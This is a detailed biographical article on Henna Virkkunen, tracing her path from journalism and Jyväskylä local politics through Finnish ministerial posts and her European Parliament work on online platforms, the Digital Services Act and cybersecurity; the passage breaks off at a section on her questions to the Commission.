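# Henna Virkkunen: from Finnish minister and MEP to Executive Vice-President of the European Commission

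## Education, local politics and rise in the National Coalition Party, to 2008

Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician, has been the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy since 1 December 2024. Her portfolio includes the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence and online platforms, as well as internal security and the protection of democracy. She previously held three ministerial posts in Finland and spent ten years in the European Parliament.

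The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and checks that governments and companies follow them. Each of the 27 member states supplies one commissioner. An Executive Vice-President is a senior commissioner who runs a portfolio and coordinates the work of other commissioners. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets stricter duties for riskier uses. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms on illegal content, user rights and the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Henna Virkkunen* page lists among her tasks "rapid and effective" enforcement of the DSA and a strategy to spread the use of AI in industry and public services, so she has to both promote digital technology and police parts of it.

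Virkkunen belongs to the National Coalition Party (Kokoomus), Finland's main centre-right party. Kokoomus is a member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and Virkkunen sat with the EPP group in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2024.

### Journalism and research in Jyväskylä

Born in 1972 in Joutsa, a small municipality in Central Finland, Virkkunen grew up in Alavus, in the neighbouring region of South Ostrobothnia. As a young woman she worked as a groom with horses in Finland and Denmark. Her professional career began in Jyväskylä, the largest city in Central Finland. According to the European Parliament's *Curriculum Vitae* for her, from her 2024 confirmation, she worked from 1993 to 1998 as a freelancer and as a journalist with the regional daily *Keskisuomalainen*. In 1998 she was an assistant spokesperson in the communications office of the University of Jyväskylä.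 The same year she became a partner and communication planner at Medita Communication, where she stayed until 2003. She then returned to the university on a research grant until 2006.

She earned her degrees fairly late, while working in these jobs. When it announced an award for her public support of the university, the University of Jyväskylä (2023) said she had started through the Open University, which lets people take university courses without being admitted to a degree programme. She completed a bachelor's degree in 2000, a master's in journalism in 2001 and a licentiate in journalism in 2006. Some online biographies date the master's to 1999 and the licentiate to 2007, but the CV she submitted to the European Parliament is a better guide, and Finnish listings of communication theses also date her licentiate thesis to 2006.

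A licentiate is an optional Finnish research degree between the master's and the doctorate. Candidates take postgraduate courses and write a thesis smaller in scope than a doctoral dissertation, and some then go on to a doctorate. The European Parliament's German version of her CV roughly equates the degree with a German doctorate. That overstates the licentiate, which Finnish universities award separately from the doctorate, and she lists no doctorate.

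Her thesis, whose title translates as "The minister has only himself to blame", examined as news events the scandals that led Finnish ministers to resign between 1992 and 2003. The earliest involved Kauko Juhantalo, a trade and industry minister whom a special court for ministers later convicted of seeking favours from a bank for his own businesses. The latest involved Anneli Jäätteenmäki, who resigned as prime minister in June 2003, about two months after taking office, in a dispute over leaked foreign ministry papers on Iraq. By the time Virkkunen finished the thesis, she was herself chairing Jyväskylä's city council and sitting on her party's national executive, so she could expect the same press to take an interest in her.

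### The 1994 referendum

In *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, her written answers to the European Parliament before it voted on her appointment, Virkkunen wrote that she entered politics because of the "Yes to membership" movement, which campaigned for Finland to join the European Union. She called the referendum on membership a defining moment and said her side wanted Finland to belong to a group of open European societies that respect human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. About 57% of voters chose membership on 16 October 1994, and Finland joined on 1 January 1995.

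In an older first-person biography, on the EPP Group's *Henna Virkkunen* page, she instead emphasised that she joined the National Coalition Party when the debate over EU membership was at its hottest and Finland was in its worst depression, with high youth unemployment. Trade with the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, a banking crisis followed, and unemployment rose from about 3% in 1990 to more than 16% in 1994. Virkkunen was 22 at the time of the referendum, so youth unemployment affected her own generation.

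The two versions are compatible, but both date from long after the event, and a candidate for the Commission has good reason to stress a pro-European beginning. The chronology still supports her account, since she stood for the city council two years after the referendum, for a party that had backed EU membership.

Supporters of EU membership made both economic and security arguments. Since January 1994 Finland had belonged to the European Economic Area, which gave it access to most of the EU's single market in return for adopting the market's rules. Membership would give Finland a vote on these rules, which it already had to apply. Many supporters also hoped that membership would stabilise the economy and lower food prices. On security, they pointed to Finland's long border with Russia, whose future was uncertain, and argued that membership would tie Finland to western Europe without requiring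 it to join NATO.

Opponents of EU membership were strongest in the countryside and the north. Farmers expected their prices to drop to EU levels, at which producers with such a short growing season could not compete, and their union campaigned for a No. Others objected that a small state, independent only since 1917, would hand decisions to institutions in which it had few votes, and that a common foreign policy would weaken its neutrality. Some on the left feared for the welfare state. The question split the Centre Party, the main party of rural Finland, even though its leader, Esko Aho, was the prime minister who took the country into the EU. The farmers lost the vote but won a concession in the accession treaty, which let Finland pay long-term national aid to agriculture in the north.

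### City, region and party

In October 1996, at 24, Virkkunen won a seat on Jyväskylä's city council, which she took up in 1997. She later told the European Parliament that journalism was her profession before politics, though the two overlapped for about a year. She kept the seat until 2016, through all her ministerial posts and her first two years as a member of the European Parliament, and returned to the council in 2021.

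Virkkunen chaired Jyväskylä's city council from 2005 to 2008. A Finnish municipal council sets the local income tax rate, passes the budget, approves land-use plans and appoints the municipal board, which prepares and carries out the council's decisions. Municipalities ran the schools and day care and, until 2023, were also responsible for health care and social services, which then moved to separate regional authorities. The chair leads the council's meetings and is one of the city's most prominent elected politicians, but a city manager and the board handle daily administration. The post so gave her more practice in brokering agreement between parties than in running an organisation. At the start of 2009, just after her term ended, Jyväskylä merged with the surrounding rural municipality and neighbouring Korpilahti, and its population grew by about half.

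She was also a member of the Central Finland Regional Council from 1997 to 2004 and its vice-chair from 1999 to 2005, according to her European Parliament CV. The end dates may differ because one marks the municipal elections of October 2004 and the other the handover some months later. Finnish regional councils belong to the municipalities of their region, which choose the members. They draw up regional land-use plans and development programmes, and after 1995 they helped to plan how their regions would use EU structural funds.

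Her posts in the National Coalition Party ran in parallel:

- vice-chair of the policy committee, 1999–2004
- member of the party executive, 2004–2006
- chair of the Central Finland section, 2004–2006
- chair of the women's section, 2008–2011
- vice-chair of the party, 2008–2014

The National Coalition Party lost seats in the 2003 parliamentary election and went into opposition. In 2004, as it rebuilt, it chose a new chair, the 32-year-old Jyrki Katainen, who later became prime minister. Virkkunen, a year younger, joined the party's executive and took over its regional section the same year. The regional post gave her a base among the members who would campaign in Central Finland at the next election. She later headed the women's section, and in her answers to the European Parliament she cited that work as practical evidence of her commitment to equality.

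A vice-chair stands in for the party chair when necessary and helps run the party between congresses. Delegates from local associations elect the vice-chairs by ballot at the party congress. Contests can be very close. At a later congress, MTV Uutiset reported, four candidates competed for three places, and a serving minister lost by 0.4 votes to the last of the winners, who had 409.4. The fractions arise because some local associations may send a delegate who holds only a fifth of a vote. Because local delegates elect them, vice-chairs depend on activists across the country. Virkkunen won the post in only her second year as a member of parliament, which suggests that she already had support well beyond Jyväskylä.

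### The 2007 parliamentary election

Finland elected a new parliament on 18 March 2007. As the Robert Schuman Foundation's *General elections in Finland 18th March 2007* (2007) explained beforehand, Finns elect the parliament's 200 members every four years by proportional representation, using the D'Hondt method. Each voter picks one candidate, and the vote also counts for that candidate's party. Within each district, officials rank a party's candidates by their personal votes. The first candidate receives a comparison figure equal to the party's whole vote in the district, the second half of it, the third a third, and so on. The district's seats go to the candidates with the highest figures across all parties. Candidates therefore compete with others in their party for a high ranking but also depend on them to bring in votes.

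Virkkunen stood in Central Finland, which had ten seats. (Some online biographies give her constituency as Helsinki, but the official results leave no doubt.) She received 6,133 votes, according to Statistics Finland's *Eduskuntavaalit 2007* (2009), the fourth-highest personal total in the district. Three candidates did better:

| Candidate | Party | Personal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mauri Pekkarinen | Centre Party | 9,102 |
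| Susanna Huovinen | Social Democrats | 8,365 |
| Anne Kalmari | Centre Party | 8,266 |
| Henna Virkkunen | National Coalition Party | 6,133 |

She won about 29% of her party's 21,008 votes in the district, more than twice as many as the next candidate on its list, Ahti Vielma, who had 2,969. The colleagues she beat included a sitting member of parliament. The party took one seat, and another 115 votes for its list would have won it a second. Vielma's comparison figure was half the party's total, or 10,504, and the tenth and last seat went to a Left Alliance candidate with 10,561.

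Nationally, the National Coalition Party rose from 40 seats to 50, while the Social Democrats fell from 53 to 45, according to Statistics Finland's *Confirmed result. Numbers of elected MPs by party and constituency*. Deloy and Levy (2007) wrote in *Rise of the right and a clear set back* that the Centre Party of the prime minister, Matti Vanhanen, had "just managed to win", with 23.1% of the vote and 51 seats. Vanhanen formed a new coalition that brought the National Coalition Party back into government. Virkkunen joined parliament's education and culture committee and its environment committee, and in December 2008 she became minister of education.

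## Finnish minister for education, local government and transport, 2008-2014

Virkkunen became minister of education on 19 December 2008, 21 months after entering parliament. Her predecessor and party colleague, Sari Sarkomaa, had resigned to spend more time with her three young children, according to ACA, a Brussels association for international cooperation in higher education. The ministry had two ministers, and Virkkunen was responsible for schools, universities and research.

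She kept the post when Mari Kiviniemi of the Centre Party succeeded Matti Vanhanen as prime minister in June 2010. The National Coalition Party became the largest in parliament in the April 2011 election, and its chair, Jyrki Katainen, formed a six-party government. On 22 June 2011 he made Virkkunen minister of public administration and local government, a post in the Ministry of Finance. She also took on transport on 4 April 2014, because the Left Alliance, whose Merja Kyllönen had been transport minister, had left the coalition over spending cuts. Virkkunen gave up both portfolios on 24 June 2014, after winning a seat in the European Parliament.

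### The university reform she inherited

The Universities Act of 2009 was the largest law of her time at the education ministry, but she did not start it. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle yliopistolaiksi ja siihen liittyviksi laeiksi* (2009), the bill with its explanatory memorandum, traces the work to December 2005. That month the ministry, then under a Social Democrat, asked the judge Niilo Jääskinen and the professor Jorma Rantanen how universities could gain more control over their finances. A year later they recommended separating the universities from the state. Vanhanen's government put the idea in its programme in 2007, and in August 2008 Sarkomaa's ministry circulated a draft law, which drew 160 responses.

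Virkkunen also inherited from Sarkomaa the plan for Aalto University, a merger of Helsinki's university of technology, its school of economics and its university of art and design. ACA reported that more than 5,400 people had signed a petition against it. Some opponents thought an art school did not belong in an institution meant to make the economy more competitive, while others expected the new university to take money from other universities. The state and its partners from business and the professions signed the founding deed in June 2008, six months before Virkkunen took office.

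Her own part was to finish the bill, defend it in public and get it through Parliament.

### What the Universities Act changed

Finland had 20 universities under the education ministry, all state-owned since the mid-1980s. Legally they were accounting offices of the state. They followed the same budget and property rules as any other agency and had no assets of their own apart from donation funds and some old endowments.

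The reform made most universities independent institutions under public law, while Aalto and Tampere University of Technology became foundations under private law. Parliament still decides by statute which universities exist. The reform also reduced their number to 16 through mergers in Helsinki, Turku and eastern Finland.

The state remained the main funder and degree courses stayed free, except that universities could try out fees for students from outside the European Economic Area. But universities could now own capital, invest it and decide how to use a surplus. Their buildings passed to companies they owned jointly with the state. The state committed €500 million to Aalto's capital, and business and other donors were to add €200 million by the end of 2010.

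Under the old law the rector chaired the university's board. Professors, other staff and students had their own seats, and outsiders could fill at most a third. The bill gave outsiders half the seats at the public-law universities, including the chair, and let the board choose the rector, though the university community would still elect the board.

University staff also stopped being civil servants and became employees under contract. According to the Finnish Government, the two kinds of employment were nearly the same in law, but the differences it listed matter. An unlawfully dismissed civil servant stays in the job without a break, while an unlawfully dismissed employee is entitled only to compensation. However, an employee given a temporary contract without a lawful reason counts as permanent, whereas a civil servant could claim only compensation. The change therefore weakened the protection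 of people with secure posts and gave some new protection to those on temporary contracts, including many younger researchers.

### The case for the reform and the protests

The government argued that Finnish universities were competing for money and talent with foreign ones that had more freedom. In a 2006 review, the OECD had praised the results of Finnish higher education but recommended making universities separate legal persons, so that they could find other sources of income and move staff and money to where they needed them.

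When she opened Finland's Science Days in January 2009, Virkkunen told researchers that financial independence would strengthen academic independence. She responded to fears about outsiders on university boards by saying that universities would choose the outsiders and could pick scholars, including their own docents (qualified academics who may teach at a university without holding a post there). She also said that the ministry would continue to steer universities, but less than before.

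The reform already faced opposition during the consultation. Most respondents thought it necessary, but the national student federation, most staff unions and a few universities wanted insiders to keep a majority on the boards. The unions also wanted staff to remain civil servants, a status that several respondents considered a safeguard of academic freedom. Helsingin yliopiston tieteentekijät (2009), the association of researchers at the University of Helsinki, likened the reform in its newsletter to a train travelling at 300 kilometres an hour.

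Helsingin Sanomat, Finland's largest daily, reported that about 1,000 people demonstrated in central Helsinki in February 2009, shortly before the bill reached committee. Some students came by bus from Jyväskylä, and others protested in five other university cities. The Helsinki demonstration ended with protesters occupying the university's administration building, where about 70 people remained that evening. An appeal on behalf of the occupiers, republished by the New York artists' collective 16 Beaver Group (2009), warned that business people and politicians would take key seats on university boards and that fees for non-EU students would set a precedent for charging everyone.

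Academics disagreed about what independence meant. *Yliopisto ja ideologia* (Kangasjärvi, 2014), a master's thesis on the debate, analysed two columns from the same journal. The Helsinki philosopher Thomas Wallgren called the Act a "colonisation law". His colleague Ilkka Niiniluoto, a former rector of the university, described the reform as a struggle for independence. Niiniluoto meant independence from the ministry, which the bill did offer. Wallgren's side worried about who would take the ministry's place.

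In Parliament, the Social Democrats submitted a complete rival bill, although one of their own ministers had commissioned the first study. Peltonen (2009) accepted in *Yliopistolaki* that universities had to change but wanted firmer guarantees of their independence and of a university network covering the whole country.

The protests had some effect. A columnist in Kansan Uutiset, the Left Alliance's newspaper, admitted doubting in January that the activists would achieve much, but described how the movement grew until members of parliament had a hard time at a public hearing. The final Act lowered the outsiders' guaranteed share of the board from half to 40%, though the chair still had to come from outside. Parliament also attached a resolution calling for adequate core funding, shared fairly among all disciplines (Finnish Parliament, 2009). The Act took effect on 1 January 2010.

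Later events confirmed some of the critics' fears about money. In June 2009 Virkkunen told ScienceGuide, a Dutch higher education site, that investing in universities mattered most in lean times, and *Fins hoger onderwijs* (2009), the site's article, noted that core funding would keep rising with costs. Katainen's government, in which she held another post, froze this cost adjustment for 2013. Fees for students from outside the European Economic Area became compulsory in 2017, but Finnish and other EU students still pay nothing for a degree.

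### The lesson-hour dispute

The plan to change what children study in basic school was Virkkunen's own. The lesson-hour distribution (*tuntijako*) is a government decree that sets how many lessons each subject gets over the nine years, counted in units of one lesson a week for a school year. Vahasalo, Hänninen and colleagues (2010) explained in *Perusopetuksen tavoitteet* that the government revises it only about once a decade. The national education agency and then the municipalities write their curricula to fit it. Parliament has almost no say, so these 15 members from six parties, including Virkkunen's, asked for a debate.

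Virkkunen's ministry appointed a working group on 3 April 2009, and she received its report on 2 June 2010. Its main proposals were:

- a rise of four in the minimum number of weekly lessons, which had stood at 222 since 1993
- many more optional studies
- ethics and drama as new subjects
- a first foreign language by the second grade at the latest, with at least three languages to choose from
- a duty on municipalities to offer a further, voluntary language by the fifth grade

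The municipalities objected first of all to the cost. Kuntaliitto's *Perusopetuksen yleiset valtakunnalliset tavoitteet ja tuntijako* (2010), the response of their national association, put the bill at just over €150 million a year:

| Item | Estimated cost, € million |
|---|---|
| More lessons | 29.5 |
| Wider choice of languages | 75.7 |
| More optional studies | 24.3 |
| Introducing the new timetable and curriculum | 14.1 |
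| New textbooks and materials | 10.1 |
| Total | 153.7 |

The last two items look like one-off changeover costs, so the permanent annual cost was probably nearer €130 million. Even that was a lot for municipalities that were already cutting school budgets and paid almost two-thirds of the cost of basic education.

Kuntaliitto also doubted that the extra lessons would make schooling more equal, which was the working group's reason for them. Differences between schools accounted for 5.8% of the variation in Finnish pupils' results in PISA, the OECD's international test, compared with an average of 34% across OECD countries. More than half of Finland's municipalities had fewer than 6,000 residents, and the association expected some of them to struggle to find language teachers. It did support the earlier start to the first language and a smaller increase in optional studies.

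The report came with six dissenting opinions, and of the parties that took part, only the representatives of the National Coalition Party and the Swedish People's Party accepted it as it stood, according to Kansan Uutiset's *Mureneeko peruskoulu*. Paavo Arhinmäki, the leader of the Left Alliance, told the paper that optional mathematics would in practice sort children by ability. He attributed Finland's PISA results to teaching different kinds of learners in the same classroom.

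Arhinmäki was in opposition and could not stop a decree, but the coalition parties could, since they settle such questions among themselves. The most likely obstacle was the Centre Party, which held the prime minister's office and was strongest in the small rural municipalities that the language duties would have burdened most. The government had planned to issue the decree early in 2011 but had not issued it by the April election.

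Katainen's government appointed a new working group and issued a decree on 28 June 2012, a year after Virkkunen left the education ministry. The decree kept the minimum at 222 lessons and left out ethics and drama. The timetable in the City of Tampere's *Perusopetuksen tuntijako* (2023), which follows the decree, starts the second compulsory language, Swedish for most pupils, in the sixth grade, as the 2010 group had wanted.

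### Merging the municipalities

In her next post, Virkkunen was responsible for Finland's municipalities. There were 336, 16 of which were in the autonomous Åland Islands and outside the reform. Even the smallest had to arrange the full range of local services, alone or with its neighbours.

She argued that the large post-war generation was retiring, so demand for care would rise while the number of taxpayers and available staff fell. In a municipality of a few thousand people, a handful of expensive patients can unbalance the budget. Larger municipalities could spread such risks and employ specialists. Around the cities, where people lived in one municipality and worked in another, a merger would also put housing and transport under a single council. She had seen this first-hand, since Jyväskylä agreed to its own merger while she chaired the council.

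In March 2011, the previous government, with a Centre Party minister in charge of municipalities, had appointed the working group that prepared the reform. Kansan Uutiset reported that Virkkunen said she had adjusted the group's brief a little. She recruited Arto Koski from the municipalities' association to help lead the preparation. She wanted a model by the end of 2011 and a law in force in 2013, but the association thought 2017 was soon enough.

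In February 2012 the group published a map on which 66 to 70 municipalities replaced the existing ones. Many local councils rejected it. The Centre Party, now in opposition, argued that the government was imposing mergers and that services would move to the new municipal centres, leaving villagers with long journeys and little influence. It wanted to keep the existing municipalities because they were close to residents, and to give the most expensive services, above all health care, to regional bodies. This was a serious alternative because it addressed the same problem of scale without abolishing any councils.

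Some lawyers objected to how the government was working. KAKS, a foundation that funds local government research, collected essays by specialists, including six professors of administrative or public law. Matti Niemivuo questioned the timetable, and Anssi Keinänen called the coming bill a nightmare for parliamentary committees.

In June 2012 the government reported to Parliament on the reform's progress. The administration committee heard Virkkunen in person, as the Finnish Parliament's *Hallintovaliokunnan mietintö 13/2012 vp* (2012) records. The law that followed, in force from July 2013, contained no map. It set criteria instead, and a municipality that met one of them generally had to investigate a merger with its neighbours:

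- fewer than about 20,000 residents, the population the government thought necessary for running services
- fewer than 80 local jobs for every 100 employed residents
- at least a quarter of employed residents commuting to the main town of the area
- serious financial trouble

The law made exceptions for sparsely populated areas and islands, among others. After the investigation, the councils voted on whether to merge. The government offered grants to municipalities that agreed, and could impose a merger only where a municipality's finances had collapsed.

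Few municipalities merged. Mergers agreed before the law existed had already reduced their number to 320 in January 2013. Once her law had had time to take effect, the number was 317 in 2015 and 313 in 2016, a drop of seven from 2013. The 2012 map would have removed well over 200.

Local resistance was only part of the reason. An investigation required little of a council, which could shelve a result it disliked. In March 2014 the government and the opposition also agreed to move responsibility for health and social care to five large regions. That plan later failed as well, but it removed the main reason for the 20,000-resident threshold while municipalities were still investigating.

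The Centre Party won the 2015 election. That autumn, the Finnish Government's bill *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi kuntarakennelain muuttamisesta* abolished the duty to investigate, along with its criteria and deadlines, but kept grants for voluntary mergers. Anu Vehviläinen, the Centre Party minister responsible for municipalities, opened the debate on 13 October 2015, according to the Finnish Parliament's *Punkt i protokollet PR 49/2015 rd* (2015). Health and social care moved from the municipalities to regional authorities in 2023, much as the Centre Party had wanted in 2012.

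### Public-sector IT

Virkkunen's post also covered public-sector information technology, because the Ministry of Finance steered it for both the state and the municipalities. She again inherited the legal basis, an Act passed under the previous government that came into force in September 2011. It allowed the ministry to set common standards so that public bodies' systems could work together.

One of two projects that took shape during her term was Valtori, a shared IT centre for the state, which started work in March 2014. Until then, ministries and agencies had bought and run their own networks, workstations and servers. Valtori was to take over these general services, while agencies kept the systems specific to their work, such as tax or police registers. The change was meant to save money and improve security, but it also made many agencies dependent on one supplier.

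The other project was a data-exchange layer based on Estonia's X-Road, in use there since 2001. Each agency keeps its own register, instead of adding its data to one large database, and connects it through a security server. When one agency needs a fact that another holds, its server sends a signed and encrypted request. The other server checks that the first agency has permission, returns the answer and logs which organisation asked for what. Citizens therefore do not need to supply the same information twice.

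Katainen and the Estonian prime minister, Andrus Ansip, digitally signed a cooperation agreement in December 2013. Finland's own layer opened in November 2015, more than a year after Virkkunen left office. She was the responsible minister when Finland chose the Estonian technology, but her successors had to persuade agencies to connect to it.

### Transport, April to June 2014

Virkkunen held the transport portfolio for less than twelve weeks, alongside local government and during a European election campaign. That was too little time to prepare and pass a law of her own. The universities bill had taken six months to get from public consultation to a parliamentary committee, after years of work by officials. In so short a term, a minister can present bills drafted under a predecessor, sign decrees and speak for Finland at meetings of EU transport ministers.

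Virkkunen also had little new money to allocate, because the government had settled its spending limits for the coming years just before she took over, in the same negotiations that led the Left Alliance to leave. Larger choices about roads and railways were therefore left to the government that Alexander Stubb formed on 24 June, in which Paula Risikko took over both of Virkkunen's portfolios.

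## Member of the European Parliament, 2014-2024

Virkkunen won a seat in the European Parliament in three consecutive elections. Finland is a single constituency in European elections, so candidates compete for votes nationwide, and personal votes decide who takes a party's seats. Her party, the National Coalition Party, came first each time. In May 2014 it won 22.6% of the vote and three of Finland's 13 seats. Its top candidate, Alexander Stubb, became prime minister a month later and gave up his seat to Petri Sarvamaa. In May 2019 the party won 20.8% and again took three seats. In June 2024 it won 24.8% and four of 15 seats. Virkkunen was the only one of the four winners who had sat in the Parliament before.

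Parltrack, a site that compiles the Parliament's records, lists her as a full member of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) for all ten years. She was a substitute on the transport committee from 2014 and a full member from March 2021. Substitutes can speak and propose amendments, but they vote only in place of an absent full member from their group.

### What a rapporteur can change

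The Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, amend and adopt the Commission's draft laws. In the Parliament, one committee usually leads on each proposal and appoints a rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts the committee's amendments, looks for a majority and later helps to negotiate the final text with the Council. The rapporteur therefore has a good deal of influence over the wording but no veto. The committee can vote down the rapporteur's amendments, the full Parliament can change the committee's text, and nothing becomes law unless the Council agrees.

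The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate compromises for them. The EPP was the largest group throughout Virkkunen's time in Parliament, so a rapporteur who ignored its shadow rapporteur risked losing the vote.

Other committees can send the lead committee an opinion, which is mostly a list of amendments, and the lead committee can normally reject them all. An associated committee, as the industry committee (ITRE) was on the Digital Services Act (DSA), has stronger rights. The lead committee has to accept the associated committee's amendments on matters that belong to the associated committee alone. If the lead committee rejects its amendments on shared matters, the associated committee can put them to the full Parliament.

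### The 2017 report on online platforms

Virkkunen and Philippe Juvin, a French EPP member, wrote an own-initiative report on online platforms as co-rapporteurs for ITRE and the consumer protection committee, in response to a Commission paper of May 2016. An own-initiative report leads only to a resolution, which asks the Commission to act but cannot oblige it to.

The term "online platform" covers services as different as a search engine and a site for renting rooms, so it was unclear whether the EU should define it at all. Agence Europe's *Definition of platforms discussed at European Parliament* reports that members disagreed on this at a joint committee meeting in March 2017 and that several wanted separate categories.

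The Parliament adopted the resolution on 15 June 2017 by 393 votes to 146, with 74 abstentions. As the European Parliament's *Online platforms and the digital single market* summarises it, members:

- rejected a single EU definition and wanted the laws for each sector to define the platforms they covered
- asked for a thorough impact assessment before any new rules
- asked the Commission to clarify when platforms are liable and how they should handle reports of illegal content
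- wanted platforms to let users report false news, and the Commission to consider legislation to limit its spread
- wanted the Commission to give priority to helping European start-ups and platforms grow

The day before the vote, Virkkunen told the Parliament that European companies accounted for only a very small share of platforms' market value and that Europe must not over-regulate. Her speech, in Finnish, appears in the European Parliament's *Agenda Europeia para a Economia Colaborativa* (2017), the record of a joint debate on platforms and the collaborative economy. She preferred to review the rules sector by sector, and said suitable laws often existed already but countries had not applied them well enough. She considered hate speech and fake news harder to deal with, and wanted clearer guidance from the Commission on removing content, but said platforms neither could nor wanted to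 act as a truth commission.

Juvin disagreed with Virkkunen about liability. Under an EU directive from 2000, a company that stores users' content is not liable for it until it learns the content is illegal, and must then act quickly. Virkkunen said this worked very well for trade in goods. Juvin argued that the rules had to change because many platforms now also selected, recommended and made money from the material they stored.

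Members to their left were more concerned about workers. Joachim Schuster, a German Social Democrat who spoke for the employment committee, said platforms should not gain their advantage by undercutting wages and social protection. Tania González Peñas, of the Spanish left-wing party Podemos, said platforms should follow the same labour rules as their traditional competitors. The resolution Virkkunen had drafted was mainly about markets, consumers and content.

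Pierre Moscovici, speaking for the Commission, took the report as support for enforcing existing law before writing new rules. The Commission issued guidance on illegal content that autumn, and in 2018 it proposed a law on how platforms treat the businesses that sell through them. But in December 2020 it proposed the DSA, which put a general definition of online platforms into a law for all sectors. This was close to what the Parliament had advised against in 2017.

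### The opinion on the Digital Services Act

By 2021 Virkkunen accepted a general law. In the justification for ITRE's opinion, which the European Parliament (2021) published with the lead committee's report, she wrote that she had left many of the Commission's choices unchanged because she found them well reasoned. These included its approach to removing illegal content, challenges to moderation decisions and researchers' access to data. She had also kept to matters within ITRE's remit and urged other rapporteurs to do the same.

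Her main concern was paperwork, especially for small companies. She wanted to exempt micro and small enterprises (those with fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover) from several duties she thought too detailed or expensive for them. The final law exempts them from most of the duties specific to online platforms and from annual reports on content moderation, unless they reach the size of a very large platform. However, the Commission's proposal already contained the main exemptions, so she can take only part of the credit.

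ITRE adopted the opinion in September 2021. It has more than 100 amendments, on subjects from encryption to advertising, and not all of them came from her. The three below had different fates:

| Question | Commission's proposal | ITRE's amendment | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does a user's notice make a host aware of illegal content? | When the notice contains the required details | Only if a diligent host can also identify the illegality from it | Only if a diligent host can identify the illegality without detailed legal analysis |
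| When does the law cover a service with no base in the EU? | When it has many users in the EU or targets EU countries | Only when it targets EU countries | When it has many users relative to a country's population, or targets EU countries |
| Can very large platforms remove press articles that break their own terms? | Yes, with regard for users' rights | No | Yes, with regard for rights including media freedom |

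The amendment on notices fits her stated aim of legal certainty. A host that knows about illegal content and does nothing can become liable for it, so under the Commission's wording it might have deleted anything reported in a properly completed complaint. The final wording is close to ITRE's, though others in the Parliament and the Council wanted a similar safeguard.

The lead committee made much the same change on services outside the EU in the law's preamble, so the stricter test was probably lost in negotiations with the Council. The proposed ban on removing press articles also failed. A 2024 law on media freedom gave publishers weaker protection, generally 24 hours to respond before a very large platform removes their content for breaking its terms.

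The lead rapporteur, the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose, wanted to go further than Virkkunen in regulating how platforms work. She proposed that recommender systems, which choose what users see, should need the user's consent to use personal profiles, even on smaller platforms. She also wanted the Commission to be able to assess the largest platforms' algorithms and penalise the companies. ITRE stayed closer to the Commission, which wanted very large platforms to offer an option without profiling but not to make it the default. The final law follows the Commission on this point.

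The final law is closer to Schaldemose's position on advertising to children than to ITRE's. ITRE asked only that very large platforms use their "best efforts" not to permit behavioural advertising to under-18s. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, but exempts small companies.

The Greens/EFA group's speakers included two members of the Pirate parties, who were more worried about state and corporate control over speech. In the plenary debate of January 2022, recorded in the European Parliament's *Πράξη για τις ψηφιακές υπηρεσίες (συζήτηση)* (2022), Patrick Breyer asked for a right to use services anonymously wherever possible. Mikuláš Peksa warned that an authority in one country could order the deletion of content that was legal in another. The Left was active in ITRE, where Marisa Matias of Portugal was its shadow rapporteur.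 Parltrack's *Activities of Marisa MATIAS related to 2020/0361(COD)* lists 87 amendments by her on the DSA, compared with 76 under Virkkunen's name.

Virkkunen also spoke in the same debate about small firms, growth and fair competition. She said companies from outside the EU should follow European rules when they operated in its market. Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP colleague speaking for the legal affairs committee, called the text too timid, so her caution did not simply reflect the group's position.

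The large platforms and their trade associations wanted to keep the limits on liability and lobbied against restrictions on targeted advertising, which they said small businesses relied on. They also opposed special treatment for the press. ITRE's amendment on notices suited them, its mild position on advertising to children did them little harm, and its protection for press articles went against them. This mixed result does not suggest that ITRE simply adopted the platforms' position.

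### Cybersecurity and spyware

Virkkunen had more formal influence over a 2023 law on cybersecurity in the EU's own institutions, because ITRE was the lead committee and she was the rapporteur. The EU's institutions and agencies exchange sensitive information over connected systems, but their defences varied widely, so an intruder could reach a better-protected body through a weaker one.

The law requires each of them to assess its risks, adopt security measures and draw up a plan. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. A joint board supervises them, but it can only warn, advise and recommend audits, not impose fines. The law also strengthened CERT-EU, the team that helps the institutions prevent and deal with attacks.

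Virkkunen was the EPP's shadow rapporteur on the Cyber Resilience Act. The rapporteur was Nicola Danti, an Italian member of the liberal Renew group. The Act covers most products that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to business software. Manufacturers must design them securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Manufacturers can check most products' compliance themselves, but riskier types may need an outside assessment.

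Developers of free software feared that the Act would make volunteers liable for code that companies later sold. The final text exempts non-commercial projects and places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source software used in business. Virkkunen's name is on 42 amendments to the Act, but as a shadow rapporteur she negotiated for her whole group, and the result cannot be credited to any one member.

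She was also a full member of PEGA, the committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware, from March 2022 to July 2023. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything, read messages and switch on the microphone. The Parliament set up the inquiry after journalists reported that the Hungarian, Polish and other governments had used such spyware against reporters and political opponents. Finland's foreign ministry had announced in January 2022 that someone had used Pegasus to spy on its diplomats.

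Several governments barely cooperated, and the committee could not force them to testify. In June 2023 the Parliament recommended strict conditions for any use of spyware, including approval by a judge, but it could not impose them on the member states.

### Energy and road transport

Virkkunen's amendments suggest that she worked at least as much on energy and transport as on technology. Parltrack lists 4,258 under her name, many of them joint, including 263 on charging and refuelling infrastructure, 218 on nature restoration and 171 on energy efficiency. She was rapporteur for a law on tyre labels, which show buyers how a tyre affects fuel use, and one of the rapporteurs for the EU's 2021–2027 infrastructure fund. She was also rapporteur for the 2020 rules on lorry drivers' working and rest times, which stop drivers from taking their long weekly rest in the cab and require employers to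 let them return home regularly. Western governments presented such rules as protection against exploitation, while several governments in central and eastern Europe saw them as a way to keep their hauliers out. In 2024 she completed a smaller law that gave coach drivers more flexible breaks.

### Questions to the Commission

The Euronews journalist Cynthia Kroet, in *What were tech commissioner-designate Virkkunen’s policy concerns as an MEP?*, counted the questions Virkkunen put to the Commission:

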